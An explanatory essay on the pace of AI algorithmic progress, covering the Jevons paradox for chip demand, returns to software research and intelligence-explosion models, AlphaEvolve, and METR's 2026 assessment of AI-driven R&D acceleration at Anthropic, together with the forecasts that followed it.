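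The Transformer, the Chinchilla correction and reasoning models arrived within about seven years, in a field that was growing very fast. Someone who believes in the argument from luck can still call reasoning models another lucky invention. Three successes are too few to establish a rate, but they make luck a less convincing explanation than one success would.

Better data may not be a permanent source of progress. Patel and Han warn that gains may stall if synthetic data (text generated by models) is a poor substitute for new text, though they did not test this and have no particular reason to expect it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that filtering existing text probably brings only a one-time gain, but that developers may find it easier to keep producing material for later training, such as new problems for reinforcement learning.

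Agreement among published rates is weaker evidence of steady progress than it looks. Byrnes lists three estimates with halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months, but argues that they measure different things. Two concern training, and the third concerns the cost of running models, which he thinks fell mostly because developers trained small models on the outputs of better ones.

### Cheaper computation and the demand for chips

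Efficiency gains could also slow progress by reducing demand for computing. Investors feared such a fall in demand when they sold Nvidia's shares after DeepSeek's release. If companies bought fewer chips for long enough, training runs would stop growing, and the improvements that depend on larger runs would stop too.

Jevons expected greater efficiency to increase the demand for coal. In a passage quoted in *Efficiency, Conservation, and the Inescapable Jevons Paradox*, he considers blast furnaces that need less coal to make the same amount of iron. Profits rise, new investors enter the trade and iron becomes cheaper. People then buy so much more iron that the additional furnaces burn more coal than the better design saves.

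Whether this happens depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. Suppose customers run 1,000 tasks a day, each task takes 10 chip-hours, and chips are the only cost. A new method then halves the chip-hours per task, and the price falls by half:

| Elasticity | Tasks per day | Chip-hours per day |
|---|---|---|
| Before the new method | 1,000 | 10,000 |
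| 0.5 | 1,414 | 7,071 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| 1.5 | 2,828 | 14,142 |

An efficiency gain increases chip use only if the elasticity of demand is above one. But customers get more done whether the elasticity is above, equal to or below one, so a gain that shrinks the chip industry can still increase the use of AI.

In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) estimate short-run elasticities just above one for language models and conclude that the scope for Jevons's paradox is limited. At an elasticity of 1.1, halving the price would raise chip use by only 7%. They call their estimates preliminary and base them on data from Microsoft Azure and OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. The long-run elasticity may well be higher, because people need time to find new uses for a cheaper product. But if some of the measured response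 came from customers switching between rival models, the elasticity for the whole market would be lower.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025), an abstract for a talk on the same research, reports that the average price weighted by use stayed roughly flat while the price of a given level of ability fell. Customers seem to have spent much of the saving on better models.

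When computation is only part of the cost, the condition is harder to meet. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026), which discusses AI systems that evaluate work, stresses the total cost of a usable result. Suppose a legal summary costs $10 in computation and $40 in a lawyer's time to check it. Halving the computation would lower the price only from $50 to $45. Even with an elasticity of 2, customers would buy 23% more summaries, and chip use would fall by 38%.

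### What forecasters can still say

A more thorough sceptic would reject all dated forecasts because unpredictable jumps can make them wrong in either direction. Forecasts have erred both ways. Rivest's 40 quadrillion years turned out to be 17, and Coulom's ten years for Go turned out to be two, while Moravec's date of 2010 passed without human-level AI.

These failures are a good reason to distrust single dates, but a range can still be informative. Suppose a target requires a million times today's effective compute, and training compute keeps growing fivefold a year. The table uses Anson Ho's guess that efficiency improves tenfold a year, the two ends of his range (2 and 50), and a rate of 1.6-fold, about what Patel and Han measured in small models:

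| Efficiency gain per year | Growth of effective compute per year | Time to target |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 8-fold | 6.6 years |
| 2-fold | 10-fold | 6 years |
| 10-fold | 50-fold | 3.5 years |
| 50-fold | 250-fold | 2.5 years |

The ends of Ho's range differ by a factor of 25, but the resulting dates are only three and a half years apart. Growth compounds, so even a much slower rate reaches the target just a few years later, and training compute supplies part of the growth in every case.

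The 1.6-fold rate can serve as a cautious minimum, since it came from better data and small improvements to an existing design. But the 6.6-year estimate also depends on growth in training compute. If that growth stopped, the same rate of efficiency gains would take 29 years to reach the target. A forecaster should therefore state the minimum with its conditions and check whether they still hold. For example, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026.

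A forecast may also have the wrong target. The hardware Moravec predicted arrived about when he expected, but he was wrong about what it would be enough to do, and using a range of growth rates would not have corrected that error.

Forecasters can also estimate the probability that the pace will change. In a 2025 survey by METR, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good forecasting record, gave 8%.

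*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes a warning sign that researchers could measure sooner. The sign is based on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. By the paper's rough calculation, AI progress could keep accelerating without more people or computation if each additional point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15%. At that rate, a rise of about 16 points would increase productivity about ninefold. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain from its models after a rise of that size, or 9% a point, and even that is probably an overestimate.

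## AI systems that find faster algorithms

AI systems can now do some of the search for better algorithms. In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, which finds programs by trial and error, using language models to suggest what to try.

A user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a test that scores any version, for instance by its running time. AlphaEvolve then repeats a cycle:

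- It takes a high-scoring program from its database and puts it in a prompt, along with a few others for inspiration.
- Google's Gemini models propose changes. A small, fast model supplies many ideas, and a larger one supplies fewer but better ones.
- The test runs each new program and scores it, often starting with cheap checks that eliminate failures.
- The best programs go into the database. So do some that work differently, which keeps the search from settling too early on one approach.

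Bad proposals do little harm because the test rejects them. But the method works only where a computer can score an answer quickly.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, compared with 49 when Strassen's method is used twice. It found the method by improving a program that searches for such formulas. The method can be applied repeatedly to blocks of larger matrices. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, six rounds of splitting would save about 12% of Strassen's multiplications. Abraham Waksman published a method in 1970 that needs only 46 multiplications for 4×4 matrices, but it works only if a × b equals b × a. That isn't generally true when a and b are matrices, so his method can't be applied to blocks.

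Google also reported savings in its own computing. A rule that AlphaEvolve found for assigning jobs to machines recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. AlphaEvolve also made one piece of matrix-multiplication code 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. These figures imply that the code took only about 5% of the training time, so speeding it up had little effect overall. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimated for language models, a 1% saving equals three or four days of algorithmic progress.

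The most ambitious algorithmic results claimed in 2026 are OpenAI's, on multiplying numbers, multiplying matrices and satisfiability. In theory they are much larger steps than AlphaEvolve's saving of one multiplication in 49, but they are harder to verify. A computer can check AlphaEvolve's formula in moments by multiplying it out, but specialists have not finished checking OpenAI's proofs about matrices and satisfiability. That could take a while, since more than a year passed before Helfgott found the error in Babai's proof.

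### Speeding up training code

Anthropic regularly asks its new models to make a piece of training code run faster. According to *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent of its merged code* (Tom's Hardware), Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview, then unreleased, made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. These figures come from Anthropic, and nobody has audited them.

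The size of a speedup depends on how slow the original code was. Engineers have already tuned the code for large training runs, which leaves less room for improvement, so these speedups don't mean that Anthropic's own training became 17 times more efficient in 11 months.

The task also gives the model a clear goal and a clock to measure progress. It doesn't require the model to choose which experiment to run, interpret an ambiguous result, or judge whether a gain will hold in a larger model. An AI system could become excellent at this task without being able to invent anything like the Transformer.

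Anthropic also says its typical engineer merges eight times as much code as in 2021–2025. The company concedes in *When AI builds itself* that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because counting lines measures quantity rather than quality.

### When the feedback loop accelerates

If AI systems did all the work of AI research, each improvement in their software could help them find the next one. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) examine whether progress would then keep accelerating on constant hardware, a scenario they call a software intelligence explosion. In their argument, ordinary improvements would suffice, without sudden jumps, if they sped up further research enough.

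Researchers usually measure the strength of this feedback by r, the returns to software research. r is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. If r is 2, doubling research input eventually doubles efficiency twice.

Doubling the efficiency of AI systems lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same hardware. Progress then speeds up if r is above 1, because the extra research more than makes up for ideas becoming harder to find, and slows down if r is below 1.

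In the simplest model, twice as many AI researchers do twice as much research, and nothing else limits them. If the first doubling of efficiency takes four months, the rest depends on r as follows:

| r | Time for fourth doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.7 months | 8.2 years |
| 1 | 4 months | 3.3 years |
| 1.25 | 2.6 months | 1.9 years |
| 2 | 1.4 months | 1.1 years |

Ten doublings are a gain of about 1,000-fold. If r is 0.8, AI still improves a great deal, but society has several more years to adapt.

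*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives a rough calibration in which efficiency and research input both triple every year, so r is 1. In an essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho reports that published estimates of r are very uncertain and fall on both sides of 1. Some of them assume that software efficiency triples every year. If it instead grew tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, and the growth rate of research input stayed the same, r would roughly double.

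### Gains that need larger training runs

Scale-dependent gains make estimates of r too high. Researchers have measured efficiency during years when training compute was growing quickly, but compute would stay roughly constant in a software intelligence explosion. A method whose advantage grows with compute would then bring a smaller gain than it did in those years.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates the size of the error with invented figures. A company trains one model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. Training a model as good as the newer one with the 2025 algorithms would take 10^26 FLOP. The company calculates a gain of 10^26 ÷ (3 × 10^25), or about threefold.

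To remove the effect of the larger training run, the company should train a model with the 2026 algorithms using only 10^25 FLOP. In the example, matching that model with the 2025 algorithms would take 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, so the gain at fixed compute is 2.5-fold.

Davidson concludes that the correction is probably small. He guesses that companies measure algorithmic progress every few months, too short a time for training compute to grow much. The error would be far larger if a company compared its methods with those from when training runs were 1,000 times smaller. In another of his invented examples, a mixture-of-experts design gives a 1.1-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP and a fourfold gain at 10^25. If the gain grows by the same factor with every tenfold increase in compute, tripling the compute raises the gain by only about 13%.

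But even a small correction matters if r is close to 1. In Davidson's main example, efficiency grows about a quarter less on a logarithmic scale when compute is fixed. An estimated r of 1.2 would fall to about 0.9, below the threshold of 1, while an estimate of 2 would fall only to 1.5. Davidson invented the figures in his example, and he asks AI companies to publish real ones for the fixed-compute comparison.

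Ho is more cautious, and thinks it may be hard to sustain fast software progress without also increasing training compute. He calls the evidence for this shaky because it comes from small models, and he sees plausible ways for automated researchers to overcome the problem. Higher estimates of the rate of software progress raise r, while scale-dependent gains lower it, and he does not conclude which effect is larger.

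Fixed hardware also limits how many experiments researchers can run at once. Eth and Davidson treat this as one of two main obstacles, along with the months it can take to train each new generation of models. They reply that with better algorithms, experiments and training runs need less compute, so the same chips can do more of both. This reply works best for improvements that show up in small models. If an idea's benefit appears only in a very large run, a thousand AI researchers may still have to take turns testing their ideas on the same cluster.

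### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR looked for signs of this feedback inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, examining internal data and holding about 15 interviews with employees. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

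The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. METR estimates that scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

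Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. This may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, making its recent progress look faster than it was, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October, but thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the speedup may also be limited to tasks a computer can grade.

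In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic employees using the company's strongest internal model reported a much larger effect, saying on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Such reports can be badly wrong. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster, but they took 19% longer with it.

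If the 12-fold figure were right, that gain in productivity would have only doubled the pace of progress, which means each doubling of productivity would have raised the pace by about 21%. A shortage of chips for experiments could explain this, since staff who write code 12 times as fast still have to wait for the results.

METR saw no sign that a shortage of ideas, data or chips for training and experiments would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But it changed its view of these limits several times as it received more information, and it is not confident in its current view.

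Outsiders can't check most of this. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Babbush and colleagues could prove the size of their secret quantum design without revealing it, but no such proof exists for a judgment based on interviews and internal graphs.

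Anthropic had already privately reached a similar estimate. In August the company reported publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. The private version of the report gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's main indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold, though it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

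### A jump or a steeper slope

Much of the apparent acceleration came from one model. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above the trend of the company's earlier models, which had been gaining 13.6 points a year. That put it about five months ahead of the trend, a large step for one model but far short of a discontinuity by AI Impacts' standard. Claude Opus 4.7, released after Mythos Preview was announced, was only about one point above the old trend.

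To look for acceleration, Anthropic fitted one line to its models' scores before a chosen date and another to those after it. The later slope was between 1.86 and 4.28 times the earlier one, depending on the date, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of Anthropic's results for Mythos Preview. However, a single high score near the end of a short series can make a fitted line much steeper.

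Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Mythos Preview may simply be larger than Anthropic's earlier models. If so, progress could slow again once training compute returns to trend. METR's finding about compute is evidence that model size doesn't explain the whole acceleration, but the data behind it are not public.

Anthropic's unreleased models, three of which finished training between July and October 2026, provide better evidence than the public ones. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi argues that the public models alone could fit a one-time jump at Mythos followed by a return to the old rate of progress, but that the unreleased models rule this out.

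A jump could still explain part of the change. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that the scores also fit a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. Allowing ten weeks for Mythos to start affecting research raises the ratio to 1.69. dprkay warns that the error bars are very wide and that the pattern may be noise.

Whether the slope changed at all matters more to a forecaster than whether it rose 1.63-fold or 1.9-fold. Suppose the old rate was 15 points a year. A jump with no change in slope implies 15 more points over the next year, a jump with a slope 1.63 times as steep implies about 24, and a slope 1.9 times as steep implies about 29. Results from the unreleased AI models fit the two higher forecasts better, though there are only a few of these models, all from one company.

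AI progress can speed up for reasons other than AI helping with research. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, around the introduction of reasoning models, when AI agents were too weak to have caused it. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar factor in late 2025, so it may have received the same boost from large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI did.

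These explanations lead to different forecasts. If Anthropic was only late in adopting reinforcement learning, its progress should continue at the new rate or slow down as spending on the method catches up with the rest of its budget. If AI assistance is the main cause, progress should keep accelerating as the models improve. METR's guess of 80% favors AI assistance, but one change in the rate of progress isn't enough to distinguish between the explanations, and readers can't see most of the evidence behind that guess.

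### The forecasts of November 2026

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts five days after METR's assessment. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. Attributing 80% of a doubling to AI on a logarithmic scale gives about the same figure.

This acceleration was greater than careful forecasters had predicted. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of the project's models had assigned a probability of less than 4% to a 1.7-fold speedup by November. According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15- to 1.3-fold in 2026.

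The revised forecasts concern a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up AI. In August the most optimistic forecaster about speed, Daniel Kokotajlo, had put a 50% chance on this happening before 2029. Now all the forecasters expect it in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Their methods give the following dates for the superhuman AI researcher:

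| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Full model, fitted to the 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |
| Linear trend in skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in research speedup per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in Anthropic's automation of research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Exponential trend in self-reported productivity | Mid-2028 |

The agreement among these dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because the methods use much of the same data from Anthropic. The wide range of METR's estimates also makes the forecasts uncertain. If Anthropic's progress were only 1.3 times as fast as before and AI were responsible for 80% of that increase, AI alone would have made progress about 1.2 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues say they wrote quickly and may have made modeling errors, though they think it very unlikely that any would change their main conclusions.

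Employees' reports also suggest that the feedback may still be too weak to sustain itself. Their estimate of 12-fold productivity was about double their estimate for a previous model a few months earlier. If the two estimates were three or four months apart, Anthropic's index would have risen by about 7 to 10 points between them, at its recent pace of 29 points a year. Productivity would then have grown by about 7–10% per point, less than the 15% threshold in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. But this comparison is very rough, because the paper uses a different index and the productivity figures are informal estimates.

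In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) objects that forecasts of this kind rely on benchmarks that are much tidier than real work. He uses figures from OpenAI and Google on the length of task their AI systems can complete 80% of the time inside the companies. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives 26.7 hours for the best models, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply that the systems can reliably complete only tasks that take a person about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Comparing the same models in both settings gives smaller gaps, of 33 and 41 times.

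Naam's figures are consistent with METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace. Employees told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and an assistant that can reliably finish only short tasks may still be very useful. Naam also has little data from Anthropic, which may be ahead of the other two companies.

His objection is stronger against the prediction of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. To replace its researchers, a company would need AI that can run long projects with unclear goals, and neither METR's well-specified tasks nor Anthropic's coding test measures that directly. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts had implied.

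A limited supply of chips could also delay that date, because AI researchers need chips for their own work as well as for experiments. According to dprkay, the tenth of OpenAI's researchers who used AI most were each using at least $7,500 worth a day by mid-August, about twice as much as five weeks earlier. Even if the true cost to OpenAI is only a tenth of that, dprkay expects the company can afford only a few more doublings.
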